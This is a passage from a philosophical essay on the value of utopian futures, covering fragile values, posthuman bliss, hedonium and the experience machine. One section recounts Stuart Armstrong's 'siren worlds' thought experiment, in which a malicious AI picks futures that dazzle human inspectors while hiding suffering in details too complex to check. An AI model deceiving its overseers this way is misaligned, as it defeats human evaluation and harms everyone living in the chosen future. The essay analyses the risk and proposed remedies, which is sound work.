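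**Control over one's own life.** Yudkowsky wants people to make their own plans and mistakes under stable rules that are the same for everyone, rather than have even a kind and brilliant AI arrange their lives. But he also thinks extra options can do harm. Suppose a perfect and addictive virtual world is always on offer, and a person has a 0.1% chance of giving in each year. Over a thousand years, the chance of giving in at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. He proposes putting dangerous options behind locks that are hard to open, so that people who get through understand what they are doing. Someone who thinks adults should have immediate access to whatever they want will find this paternalistic.

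**Gradual improvement.** Yudkowsky thinks each person's life should get better over time, with some of the improvements coming as pleasant surprises. If one life has three equal stages at happiness levels of 10, 20 and 30, and another has them at 30, 20 and 10, both total 60, but he would choose the first. This preference has an awkward consequence, since it could be a reason to hold back good things so that life can improve later. His view on the cancer cure limits this, because nobody should stay ill for the sake of a better story.

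### Why values might be fragile

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that it isn't narrow-minded to try to shape the future, even if a good future would shock us. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings who trade goods he can't imagine and lead lives he could never understand. But he thinks such a galaxy will come about only if whatever shapes it has inherited human values in detail, and that otherwise the future will almost certainly be dull and worthless.

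Yudkowsky gives three examples, each missing one thing. A mind with all our values except boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. A mind that wanted the right feelings, but didn't care what they were about, might feel that it had made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. A third system might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though he is unsure whether that is possible.

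*In Praise of Boredom* (2009) ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would most damage the future. Boredom is also harder to specify than it sounds. As MinibearRex (2013) summarises the essay, we don't want to get bored with breathing, but we do want to get bored with the same level of a video game, even if somebody changes the shade of the pixels. A programmer who told an AI to "avoid repetition" could easily get both cases wrong.

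Some readers objected that any intelligent system would need something like boredom, because science and engineering require exploration. Yudkowsky had anticipated this. Someone who will eat a thousand dinners in a town with thirty restaurants should try a good number of them early on, but if they care only about the food, they should then go to the best one every night. This kind of exploration stops when it is no longer useful. A technologically mature civilization, with few useful discoveries left to make, might stop exploring almost entirely. The readers are right about the period before technological maturity, but Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about the long run.

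Yudkowsky's larger claim is more doubtful. In the discussion *What is human morals and metamorals?*, the economist Robin Hanson, who had read all the supporting essays, still disagreed. He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that we consider the result fortunate because we judge it by the values it gave us. His reply is consistent, but it means the futures he calls worthless are worthless by human standards, and a hedonist could reject even those standards when judging the endlessly replayed experience. The extent of the loss also depends on who is in charge. A single powerful system with slightly wrong goals could remove everything outside those goals, while many competing agents might preserve some variety by accident.

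### Telling an improvement from a loss

Yudkowsky admits that shock is no evidence that a change is good. He thinks the vast majority of possible changes make things worse, and that few discomforts come from improvement. Nearly all shocking changes can be bad even if every improvement would shock us. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 possible changes are improvements, and that all 10 would shock us, along with half of the other 990. Then only 10 of the 505 shocking changes, about 2%, would be improvements.

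A better test is whether someone could explain the change to us by appealing to things we already care about. Franklin owned slaves for decades but ended his life as president of an abolition society, without anyone rewiring his brain. The older Franklin could have given the younger one reasons he could understand, even if he resisted them. This test will miss improvements we can't yet understand, but it catches many losses.

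Another test is to wait and see whether the horror fades. One reader of *Value is Fragile* insisted on the right to be horrified by a future "for as long as I damn well please". Another replied that this wouldn't be very long if the idea behind weirdtopias is correct. That may be true, but fading horror wouldn't show that the future was good, since people also get used to prisons.

The approval of the people who live in a strange society ought to count in its favor only to the extent that they would have disapproved of a bad one. Suppose we give the society a 30% chance of being better than ours. If its people would approve with 90% probability when it is better and 20% when it is worse, their approval raises our estimate to about 66%. If someone has edited them to approve in either case, our estimate stays at 30%. A commenter on *High Challenge* made a similar point when another reader remarked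 that people turned into pure pleasure would never want it to stop. He answered that people whose brains had been replaced by jelly wouldn't object either.

An altered mind's approval can still count. A woman who recovers from depression with the help of a drug has had her mind altered, and she may judge her life more accurately than before. Her approval is some evidence that her life is good if she could have recovered and concluded that her marriage or job was a mistake. Peer's approval of carving is almost no evidence that carving is good, because he designed himself to approve of it. Approval shaped by upbringing lies somewhere in between. *31 Laws of Fun* advises changing people's surroundings before their minds, and making small changes to minds before large ones. Yudkowsky's reasons are ethics and difficulty, but another reason is that approval from people who have changed less is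 better evidence that life has improved.

Even unaltered people can approve of a bad world if someone chose it to win their approval. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described such "siren worlds" in 2014. He imagines a malicious AI whose only choice is which future worlds to show human inspectors. If they approve of one, the AI carries out the plan honestly. So it looks for a world that seems irresistible but hides terrible suffering in details too complicated for any human to check. Armstrong thinks the version that would fool him might look wrong and scary at first, with a hint of something deeper. As he studied it, he would feel that he was coming to understand his own values, and every doubt would become another confirmation, which is uncomfortably close to how a good weirdtopia is supposed to feel.

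An unlimited search for the future that most impresses the inspectors could find a siren world even without a malicious AI, because siren worlds are among the possible futures. It could also find what Armstrong calls a marketing world, which hides no deliberate evil but where all effort goes into seeming good. A world where a ruler's puppets smile on command will beat one where people are free and happy, because free people don't spend their days proving their happiness to observers.

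Armstrong's remedy is to search less hard. Suppose that, among a trillion possible worlds, one in a thousand is acceptable and one in a billion is a siren world that outscores all the others. Choosing the top scorer always gives a siren world, while choosing at random among the worlds that pass inspection gives one about once in a million tries. Armstrong also suggests choosing only among realistic options. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about humanity's future produce 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, possible worlds. If these were a random sample, the chance that they included a siren world would be only about 3%, provided that none of the decisions hands control to an AI that is trying to impress the inspectors. The drawback of searching less hard is that people would probably miss the very best worlds too.

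## Sublime visions: experience beyond the human range

The better life can become, the more people would lose by missing the very best worlds. Carlsmith thinks life could become far better than anyone can now imagine. His favourite vision of such a life is a letter to present-day humans from a being who doesn't exist yet.

### A letter from a possible future

In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2008) writes as "Your Possible Future Self", a posthuman who hopes the reader will one day become them. The posthuman also speaks for other possible people, including future children and artificial persons. They all need present-day humans to bring them into existence, so the letter is a request for help as well as a description of their lives.

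They ask for three transformations. The first is to secure life, by curing diseases, stopping ageing and eventually moving minds to something more durable than a body. The posthuman considers any death before the heat death of the universe premature if the life is good. The second is to expand cognition beyond that of any human genius, including special faculties such as humour and the appreciation of music. The posthuman thinks all of us lack other faculties without knowing it, just as people who had never been able to hear music wouldn't know what they lacked. The third is to raise wellbeing, by removing the roots of suffering from the brain and making pleasure part of everything people do. Here the posthuman advises patience, because every emotion has a function and careless changes could damage the mind.

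The posthuman can't describe this life directly, and so asks readers to remember the best moment of their own. It might have come in love, in prayer or during a conversation on a terrace at night, and it may have felt like waking up. But within an hour "the ever-falling soot of ordinary life" had covered it, and the reader began to forget how good it was. The posthuman says that posthuman life is as far beyond that moment as the sun is beyond the word "sun" written in yellow ink, but offers the moment as a sign that a higher kind of life is possible.

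Bostrom has revised the text several times since an early *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2005), and the wording above comes from his 2020 version. In the 2008 version, which Carlsmith prefers, the posthuman tells readers to look at their yellowing photographs and says that they hold "fading proof" of a higher life. Bostrom removed the photographs and the proof from the 2020 version, where the reader feels only a faint draught through a closing door. Another older text, *“Letter from Utopia” and Other Triple-S Transhumanist Media* (Bostrom, 2010), puts the best moments of human life eight kilometres above its base and the posthuman's home a million light-years up, more than a billion billion times as far. The draught is a fairer description of the evidence, since a good evening on a terrace can't prove anything on that scale.

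### Extrapolating from the best moments

Carlsmith calls the method behind the Letter "extrapolating the trajectory of life's best moments". The argument that he and Bostrom share goes roughly like this:

1. Some moments are far better than ordinary life.
2. What makes them so good depends on the physical state of the brain.
3. The human brain is far from the physical limits on size, power and speed.
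4. So physical systems could have experiences far better than any human has had.
5. If we understood those experiences, we would have reason to want them.

Most people would agree that their best moments are much better than an ordinary day, but it is hard to say how much better. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) propose that the most intense human pleasures are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and that the same is true of pains. They tested this with a small 2019 survey on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks. Respondents described their most intense pleasures and pains, then said how many times as intense the strongest of each was as the second strongest. After the researchers removed 13 likely bots or careless answers, 97 people aged 21 to 64 remained. For both pleasure and pain, at least half of those who gave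 usable answers said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the second.

Many of the same people gave much closer ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. The median was 9.6 for the most intense pleasure and 8.5 for the second most intense, a ratio of about 1.13. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suspect that people run out of room near the top of the scale, so the step from 9 to 10 can cover a very large difference in intensity.

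To get from a factor of two to a factor of a hundred, they imagine a ladder of similar steps from the mildest experience to the most intense. Seven doublings would be enough, since 2⁷ = 128. But they didn't ask how large the lower steps were, and the top one may be unusually large. Someone's wedding could feel twice as good as their second-best day, while the second-best was hardly better than the third.

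The answers also depend on memory. People reshape their pasts to fit the stories they tell about themselves, and some exaggerate, so "twice as intense" may only mean "a lot more intense". Bostrom and Carlsmith worry instead that people can't fully recall how good their best moments were. If they are right, the reported ratios may be too low, but the claim is also very hard to check by asking people. I treat the survey as weak evidence that human pleasures vary a great deal, and not as evidence of what a different kind of brain could feel.

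An intense experience needn't be a good one either. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy point out that a drug experience might rate 10 out of 10 at the time and become a source of shame later. The bioethicist Andy Miah has a broader doubt about judging life by its peaks. Writing as "Your Previous Self" in *Letter to Utopia, v1.0* (2007), his reply to an early version of the Letter, he says he can't think of his life in terms of a best experience. Even banal moments have taught him something. His love for his partner has grown through hardship they endured together, and he can't separate the bliss from the hardship. He would gladly live without kidney stones but would keep hardships like those of raising a child.

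Carlsmith can accept much of this, since he thinks the method also works for relationships and communities. One could start with a couple who understand each other better after thirty years than after three, and imagine them after three hundred. But if a marriage is good partly because of its history, no state of one person's brain can contain everything good about it, so people would need better lives and relationships as well as better brains.

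The least controversial part of the argument is that experience depends on the brain. Small changes in brain chemistry can make the difference between despair and delight. Carlsmith adds that his case needs no special theory of consciousness, only the assumption that something we care about increases in the brain and body during our best moments, and that physical systems could have much more of it. He includes systems other than brains if they are similar in the relevant ways, but nobody knows which systems are. If only living tissue can feel, a mind on a chip could describe joy at length without feeling any. Improved biological brains would still be possible, though they would probably face tighter limits.

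Carlsmith is right about the limits of the human brain. It has about 100 billion neurons, runs on about 20 watts and sends signals at a few hundred metres per second at most, while light travels about a million times as fast. But these figures concern how much a brain can process, and nobody knows how processing relates to the quality of experience. Elephants have larger brains than we do, and few people conclude that elephants are happier. A woman also has practically the same neurons during a moment of rapture as on the commuter train an hour later, so the difference must come from what her brain is doing, not its size. Better experiences may therefore not require a much larger brain, and the room for increases in size, power and speed is poor evidence of how much better experience could get.

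Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. Beings with longer lives and greater capacities could live in many more ways than we can, and he sees no reason to think that the small share open to humans includes the best ones. He compares us with a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and returns with reports of plains, lakes, forests and the sea. The tribe can reasonably expect this land to contain great riches even before anyone has explored it.

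He is probably right that the best ways of living lie outside the human range, but we can't infer how much better they are from the number of ways of living that humans can't try. Suppose that humans can try a thousand ways of living and posthumans a million, with values drawn at random from the same distribution. If every value between 0 and 100 is equally likely, the best of the thousand will average about 99.9, and the best of the million will average less than 0.1 more. If instead one way of living in a hundred is worth more than 10, one in ten thousand is worth more than 100, and so on, the best of the thousand will typically be worth about 32, and the best of the million about 1,000.

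Bostrom's and Carlsmith's arguments therefore depend on very good experiences continuing to get much better as they get rarer. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy have a little evidence of this within human life. In their simulations, a distribution with a long upper tail matched people's answers better than a bell curve did. This pattern may or may not continue in other minds.

### Two possible ceilings

Bostrom doubts that any living person's emotional capacities are already close to the best possible, because there may be whole emotions that our brains can't produce. He suggests that we may all be like a child who can't understand why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. But a child can ask adults who have been in love, while our only witness to posthuman joy is a posthuman letter writer whom Bostrom invented. Miah makes fun of this in a postscript, where a second letter arrives, apparently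 from the posthuman's successors, who write that everything has gone wrong and that people should ignore the first letter.

There are also more specific biological reasons to expect a limit. Neurons need a short rest after they fire, which restricts how fast any pattern of activity can repeat, although the limit could be far above anything people now feel. Gains might also shrink, as they do in hearing, where perceived loudness rises roughly with the logarithm of a sound's physical intensity. If pleasure worked the same way, and rose by one unit with each tenfold increase in the underlying brain activity, a millionfold increase would add only six units.

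Evolution, on the other hand, gives some support to the optimists. Strong feelings probably use energy, so natural selection should have made them just strong enough to get an animal to act. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy treat this as an argument against an enormous range of feeling in humans. But if human pleasure stops where it does because more of it was no use to our ancestors, then physics may allow much more in minds that someone has designed.

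People in prolonged bliss might still stop coping with the world, as people sometimes do in mania. Bostrom thinks that differently built minds could avoid this. Drawing on the philosopher David Pearce, he suggests that differences between greater and lesser pleasure could guide such minds as pain and pleasure guide us. Someone who touched a hot stove would feel a little less wonderful and pull their hand away. This might work, but nobody has shown that a slight dip in happiness would feel urgent enough in an emergency.

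Carlsmith thinks that if he is wrong, it is most likely because "our values are small". Better experiences might be possible, but humans might be unable to value anything much deeper or more intense than what they already have.

The gambles used earlier to compare whole futures can make this possibility more precise for a single life. Suppose a man can choose between fifty years of the best human life he can imagine and a gamble with a 1% chance of fifty years of posthuman bliss and a 99% chance of dying painlessly tonight. If he would refuse the gamble however great the bliss, then on this measure no amount of bliss is worth more than a hundred times the human life to him. I suspect most people would refuse. Carlsmith could reply that they don't know what they are refusing, and that we would recognise in Utopia something of the joy or love that first showed us how good life could be. That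 hope is reasonable, but a person who fully understood the bliss might still refuse the gamble.

Bostrom tries to show that our values don't level off within the human range. A hundred dollars means much less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but gifted musicians seem at least as eager to improve as people with little talent. He guesses that this would be true even in solitary confinement, where nobody could pay or praise them. If each improvement remains worthwhile up to the highest human level, it would be odd for the next one to be worthless. He admits that his evidence is anecdotal and that some people may have become good musicians because they wanted it unusually badly. The evidence also concerns small improvements, whereas the Letter promises a life beyond human feeling altogether.

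What people say they want is not a very reliable guide to what they would choose. In one survey that Bostrom cites, only 27% of respondents wanted to live to 100 or beyond. Yet 64% said yes when a later question asked whether living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and giving up alcohol, cigarettes and stress. If someone really offered people a posthuman life, some who now reject it might accept, and some enthusiasts might back out.

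### Whether it would still be you

When the posthuman says "I hope you will become me", Miah presumes that this isn't meant literally. He wants to rule out some more powerful being one day taking over his body. He says he is being silly, but the worry is serious. The posthuman may have a wonderful life that does the reader no good, because the reader has ceased to exist in the process of becoming posthuman.

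Bostrom takes up this worry with the example of an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs. Bloggs might agree that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. It doesn't follow that Bloggs would benefit from turning into Haydn, since he would have to lose his memories, goals and personality in the process. Bostrom thinks that becoming posthuman could be different, and that the case for survival is strongest when:

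- the person gains capacities without losing old ones
- the change is gradual
- the person freely chooses each step
- she can still use her old abilities from time to time
- she keeps her memories and many of her basic desires
- she keeps many of her relationships
- the change fits the story she tells about her life.

He doesn't require all seven. People also change a great deal when they emigrate or convert to a religion, and he thinks we shouldn't judge technological changes more strictly.

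His main reply is that everyone has already been through a radical transformation. An adult has far greater mental powers than the infant she once was, remembers almost nothing of that time, and is usually glad to have grown up. If posthuman powers normally arrived at fifty, we would feel sorry for anyone who failed to develop them.

The reply works against people who think that any large mental change amounts to death. But an infant has no career, old friends or half-finished novel to lose, so growing up can be good for her even if an equally large change would be bad for her at forty. Bostrom's conditions about memories and relationships are meant to prevent such losses, yet he slightly breaks one of them in his own story of a person who starts to become posthuman. In what may be an improvement, she stops spending weekends in the pub with old friends who talk about football and finds new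 friends with whom she can discuss more important things.

Long life creates a similar problem even without enhanced intelligence. Walter Glannon argued that nobody should want to live for 200 years, because memories and plans couldn't connect a person's earlier and later selves for so long. If a man lost 1% of his remaining psychological connections to his present self each year, about 13% would be left after 200 years. Bostrom answers that some projects take centuries, that better memory could preserve the connections, and that Glannon's reasoning would also imply that it is undesirable for a small child to grow up.

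Moving a mind to a computer is harder to defend. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) starts from two views of survival distinguished by the philosopher Derek Parfit. On the ordinary view, a future person always either is you or isn't. On Parfit's own view, survival consists of psychological or physical continuity and can come in degrees, like a nation's survival through conquest and reform.

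Suppose a technician copies your mind onto a computer, and the copy is conscious and has your memories. On Parfit's view, the copy may be you. Now suppose the technician makes a second copy on another computer. The copies are different people, so they can't both be you. Neither has a better claim to be you, so it seems that neither is. But if the first copy alone would have been as good for you as ordinary survival, an extra copy in another room can hardly change that. Parfit concluded that personal identity isn't what matters in survival.

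Weir argues that this conclusion creates a dilemma for people who hope to become machines. If the ordinary view is right, you have strong reason to care about surviving but little reason to think you would survive the change, because that view seems to require something like an indivisible soul. If Parfit is right, the change may preserve the continuity, but you should care much less whether the posthuman is you. Some philosophers accept a view like Parfit's but hold that survival still matters, and David Chalmers has argued that uploading would work whichever theory of identity is true. Weir finds both replies unsatisfactory.

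If Parfit is right, Weir's argument is less damaging than it first appears. A woman of forty should then also care less about whether she herself will be alive at seventy. She would have as much reason to care about a posthuman as about her seventy-year-old self, if both had the same continuity with her. Both futures would be worth less to her than she thought, but she would have no special reason to prefer the ordinary one.

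One can also drop the hope of survival. Weir thinks this would make the project less radical and appealing to fewer people. He is probably right about the appeal, since many people will do more to live forever than to help a stranger live well. But the Letter is also written on behalf of children and artificial persons who would never have been the same people as its readers. Parents can want their children to be happier than they were without expecting to become them. The identity objection therefore weakens the invitation to become posthuman much more than it weakens the claim that posthuman lives would be good.

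### The comparison with heaven

People who find all this too much like religion sometimes call it the "rapture of the nerds", after the Christian belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven. The resemblance is easy to see. Bostrom's posthuman mentions prayer among the sources of bliss, and a site for Secular Solstice, a non-religious winter festival, has a shortened version of *Letter From Utopia*. Bostrom opens his essay on becoming posthuman with a quotation from George Berkeley, the philosopher and bishop, who thought that anyone who had been an angel for an hour would return to this world with loathing. In his reply about identity, Bostrom also notes that many believers already expect a radical transformation after death, and that they think it will be very good for the person who goes through it.

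Carlsmith answers that Utopia would be a physical place with limited resources, conflicts to settle and other problems, and that nobody is promising perfection or eternity. The posthumans in the Letter likewise expect to die eventually. Carlsmith also sees nothing wrong with feeling hope, wonder and humility about such a future. Religions have long developed ways to think about things greater than ourselves, and he thinks some of those ways suit the subject.

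I think he is right that the resemblance doesn't refute the argument. Its premises concern brains and physics, and someone could accept them without any faith. But people have wanted to hear about endless joy for thousands of years, and a wish that strong is a reason to check the evidence more carefully. Someone describing a sublime vision can also answer any complaint by saying the reader can't yet understand. That is a good reason to start, as Carlsmith does, from experiences people have had.

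Miah is uneasy about the posthuman's apparent omnipotence and claim to greater intelligence, because humanity has suffered greatly from people who thought themselves superior. Bostrom's essay has a partial answer. A woman who lives happily to eighty has had a better life than a boy who dies in poverty at fifteen, but the two have the same moral status. He asks readers to assume the same of humans and posthumans, though posthumans might not share that assumption.

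For people alive now, perhaps the most important difference is that many believers hope to see their dead parents again in heaven, and Bostrom's posthuman can offer nothing like that. It only advises keeping liquid nitrogen ready, presumably to freeze people in the hope of reviving them later, and nearly everyone who has ever lived died too early for that. The posthuman describes guilt in Utopia as the knowledge "that we could have created Utopia sooner".

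## Whether bliss is enough

The people in Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* have so much pleasure that they sprinkle it in their tea. The posthuman who writes the letter has also read every human author and lived in palaces and gutters, and values having a mind good enough to understand its own happiness. Someone could try to create the pleasure without the rest. Whether this would lose anything important depends on what makes a life good and on what "bliss" means, since writers use the word in at least three senses.

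Constant maximal pleasure is a single unchanging feeling that isn't about anything. The usual picture is a laboratory rat that stimulates its reward circuits through an electrode for days, ignoring food, sleep and sex. With David Pearce's gradients of bliss, the idea behind Bostrom's hot stove example, people's happiness varies but they always feel wonderful. A rich life that is also very happy, like the posthuman's, contains friendship, knowledge and achievement as well as pleasure. People with gradients of bliss could live such a life, but they could also happily spend their days on trivia.

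### Raising the set-point

Pearce (1995), in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, argued that biotechnology should and would abolish suffering in all sentient life over the next thousand years or so. He predicted that the world's last unpleasant experience would have a precise date. His argument starts from the hedonic treadmill, in which people's mood tends to return to a personal set-point after good and bad events. In HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), a text based on his talks, he says twin studies show that people partly inherit this set-point. He would keep this tendency but raise the set-point, at first with better drugs and later by changing the genes that parents pass on.

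If Pearce is right, people living in the futures that Amodei and Altman envision would be disappointed. He claims that even eternal youth, unlimited wealth and superintelligence would not make people much happier on average than hunter-gatherers were, unless someone also changed their brains. He admits that this is hard to prove. The evidence he mentions is suicide rates, which are a poor measure of how happy everyone else is.

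Suppose a woman's moods run from −4 during a toothache to 6 at a concert, where zero is neutral. If geneticists could raise her set-point by 20, her moods would run from 16 to 26. The concert would still be 10 points better than the toothache, so she would still have a reason to see a dentist. Pearce says that someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven could keep that preference. Some choices would change, though. The woman might rather be unconscious than feel the toothache at −4, but she would never want an anaesthetic at 16.

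Pearce's objections to the electrode are mainly practical. Its pleasure doesn't fade, but someone whose pleasure never varies can't use it to learn anything. People with electrodes also wouldn't want to raise children, so natural selection would favour people who refused them. The 2026 edition of Pearce's *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering* (1999) opens with the Dalai Lama telling neuroscientists in 2005 that he would be the first patient for a safe electrode that removed negative emotions, if it left his intelligence and critical mind intact. Gradients of bliss are meant to satisfy that condition. But Pearce concedes that machines might one day do everything that requires attention while people enjoy uniform bliss, in which case his practical objections would no longer apply.

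He was still defending gradients of bliss in 2025, when he told the interviewer Ludwig Raal that we have an obligation to replace the biology of involuntary suffering. Nobody knows whether a mind could run on such gradients. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, asks in *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* why animals have both pleasure and pain when one might have been enough. He offers several ideas and says he remains very confused. One possibility is that animals need a fixed zero as well as a scale, to separate what is worth continuing from what to stop at once. Another is that natural selection kept whatever worked, with no pressure to reduce pain.

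### Jo Cameron

People with unusual genes are the nearest thing to a test of Pearce's programme. He points to hyperthymic people, a very small minority who are always extremely happy without being manic. He describes them as energetic, productive and creative. Their happiness still rises and falls, so they already live somewhat as he wants everyone to live.

The best-documented case is Jo Cameron, a woman in Scotland. Her doctors became curious when she was 66, because she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a normally very painful hand operation. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) describe her without naming her in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide*. She had broken a wrist, had her teeth treated and worn out a hip without needing painkillers. Scotch bonnet chillies gave her a "pleasant glow". At 70 she scored zero on standard questionnaires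 for anxiety and depression, and she said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

Cameron's body makes less than usual of FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a natural substance that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Part of the reason is a common variant of the FAAH gene, but she also lacks about 8,000 letters of DNA nearby. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than the average for four other people. Her son, who has the deletion but not the variant, is partly insensitive to pain. Her mother and daughter don't have the deletion and feel pain normally. In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023) made the same deletion in human kidney cells, and the activity of the FAAH gene fell by about half.

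Cameron married, raised two children and reached seventy with an optimistic outlook and apparently no anxiety, so a functioning human life doesn't require constant worry. But we can't infer from her case alone what would usually happen to people with her genes. Others may have died young from injuries they didn't notice, or may be so ordinary that no doctor has examined them. The family evidence also concerns pain much more than happiness, and Cameron might have been cheerful without either genetic change.

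Cameron is also a poor example of what Pearce wants. A depression score of zero means that someone has no symptoms, and plenty of people who have never felt bliss would score the same. More importantly, Pearce wants to keep pain's warning function and remove only the unpleasant feeling. Cameron often smelled her burning flesh before she noticed that she was hurt, so she lacked much of the warning too. She also forgets words mid-sentence, although it isn't clear that her genes are the cause. Her case therefore suggests that people can do without much of their fear and pain, but it gives little support to the idea that smaller pleasures could replace them.

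No one has copied her condition with a drug either. Researchers spent about twenty years developing drugs that block FAAH, but Mikaeili and colleagues report that none had successfully reached the clinic. One of them killed a volunteer in a trial, apparently because it affected other parts of the body's chemistry.

### The argument for hedonium

Gradients of bliss need minds that notice things, remember them and make choices. A hedonist who wants as much pleasure as possible may consider most of this equipment a waste of energy. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, gave a name to the alternative. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, defines "hedonium" as computing hardware arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. The argument for filling the universe with it goes like this:

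1. Pleasure is the only thing that makes a life go well, and pain the only thing that makes it go badly.
2. The value of the universe is the sum of the pleasure in it minus the pain, whoever feels them.
3. A civilization has a fixed amount of matter and energy.
4. Some arrangement of matter produces more pleasure per unit of energy than any other.
5. Copies of this arrangement are as valuable as the original.
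6. So the best use of the resources is to repeat that arrangement as many times as possible.

Suppose a civilization has a million joules and can use them on three arrangements that yield 2, 5 and 50 units of pleasure per joule. An even split gives 19 million units, while using everything on the third arrangement gives 50 million. A strict hedonist therefore has no reason to choose variety, since it produces 31 million fewer units of pleasure.

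Many people who accept hedonism in everyday life would reject this conclusion. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* describes a perfect experience repeated endlessly, which closely resembles hedonium, as an example of a worthless future. Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, suspects that people recoil because they expect to lose themselves. He notes that nobody complains about sexual ecstasy lasting too long or interrupting their sense of identity. That is true, but people return to their lives after an orgasm, and they might feel differently if nothing else followed.

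Hedonium might also be less blissful than it sounds. Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who replied to Shulman, notes that a hedonist wants the most total pleasure and doesn't care how intense each pleasure is. Suppose it takes 4 joules to sustain a mind and another *x*² joules to give it a pleasure of intensity *x*. A pleasure of intensity 10 then takes 104 joules and yields about 0.1 units of pleasure per joule. A pleasure of intensity 2 takes only 8 joules and yields 0.25 units per joule. Under these assumptions, the most efficient universe contains a vast number of mildly contented minds and no ecstatic ones.

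Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, makes a similar point about robots that spread from planet to planet making pleasure. If better experiences take more and more resources to make, the robots would create more welfare by producing many mediocre experiences than by perfecting each planet before moving on. They should aim for better experiences, though, if time is limited and further expansion yields diminishing returns.

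### Whether pain costs as much as pleasure

Shulman wrote his essay mainly to answer a question about energy. He also defined "dolorium", hardware that produces as much pain as possible per unit of energy. Let *H* be the pleasure that a joule of hedonium produces and *D* the pain that a joule of dolorium produces. If a civilization makes both, and *E*ₕ and *E*ₔ are the energy it spends on each, then

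net pleasure = *H* × *E*ₕ − *D* × *E*ₔ

Suppose a civilization uses 2% of its energy for hedonium and 1% for dolorium, perhaps because a few of its members are cruel. If a joule can produce as much pleasure as pain (*H* = *D*), there is twice as much pleasure as pain. If a joule can produce three times as much pain as pleasure, there is more pain than pleasure, even though twice as much energy went to pleasure.

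By symmetry, Shulman expects *H* and *D* to be equal. The worst human pains seem much stronger than the best pleasures, but he thinks this is a result of evolution. An animal loses all its future chances to reproduce if it dies and gains comparatively little from mating once, so selection made deadly injury feel worse than sex feels good. An engineer making hedonium wouldn't have that constraint and could make pleasure as intense as possible.

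In the comments, a reader named Gwern argued that there are far more ways for a body to be damaged than to be healthy, so painful states may be easier to produce than pleasurable ones. Shulman replied that evolution linked pain to damage because this was useful, and that artificial minds needn't have the same link. His reply convincingly removes one reason to think that pain is easier to produce, but it gives no reason to think that the two are equally easy. They may be, but people shouldn't be very confident of it.

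Knutsson (2017) doubts that there is an answer to whether pleasure or pain takes more energy to produce. He asks readers to imagine measuring fear in "fearons" and pride in "pridons". Nobody could say whether a joule produces more fearons or pridons without knowing what counts as a unit of each. Pleasure and pain have the same problem, because philosophers haven't agreed on a way to subtract one from the other. He adds that dolorium might be easier to design and build than hedonium, even if both used the same amount of energy once running.

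Pleasure might also have a much lower limit than pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes some Epicurean views on which the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If so, a perfectly content mind couldn't feel any better, and hedonium would contain only contentment. Most people's memories of falling in love count against such a low limit, but they don't show that the best pleasure could outweigh the worst pain.

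### The experience machine

The argument for hedonium fails at the first step if something besides experience makes a life go well. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, gave the best-known reason to think so. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as that of writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would believe it was all real. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not only to have the experiences.

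Most people do refuse to enter the experience machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of participants refused in a 2014 study by the philosopher Dan Weijers, and 71% in a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. But they may have refused for reasons unrelated to reality, such as worry that the machine will break, a feeling that they would be abandoning their children, or status quo bias, a preference for whatever situation they are already in.

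Felipe De Brigard tested this last explanation in 2010 by reversing the story. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education tells it, a man comes to your door and explains that your whole life has been a computer program and that the machine's operators connected you by mistake. In the wording quoted in *A response to experience machine* (2022), you can stay and have your memory of the conversation erased, or you can go back to your real life. De Brigard gave students several versions of the story.

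| What the students learned about their real life | Share who chose to stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| They are prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |
| It is nothing like the life they have known | 59% |

If people cared only about living in reality, nearly all the students would have left. The Monaco version is the most striking, because half the students stayed even though leaving offered both reality and luxury. The smaller differences in the table may not mean much, because if thirty students answer a question, a result of 46% has a margin of error of about 18 points.

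De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse Nozick's machine, but his experiments don't support a claim as strong as the chapter's title. If only the status quo mattered, the share of students who stayed in the machine in his 2010 study should be about the same as the share who stayed out of it in Weijers's study. But 84% of Weijers's students chose to stay in reality, and 54% of De Brigard's chose to leave the machine for reality, knowing nothing else about it. Averaging the two figures, a crude way to cancel out the bias, gives a clear majority of 69% for reality. The comparison is imperfect because the studies asked different people, and De Brigard's machine offered only the life they already had, without any extra pleasure.

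Some of what looks like bias may also be reasonable. A woman who learns that her life is simulated might stay because she loves her husband, even if he is simulated too. She values this particular marriage and would lose it if she left the simulation for Monaco, so her choice isn't merely fear of change.

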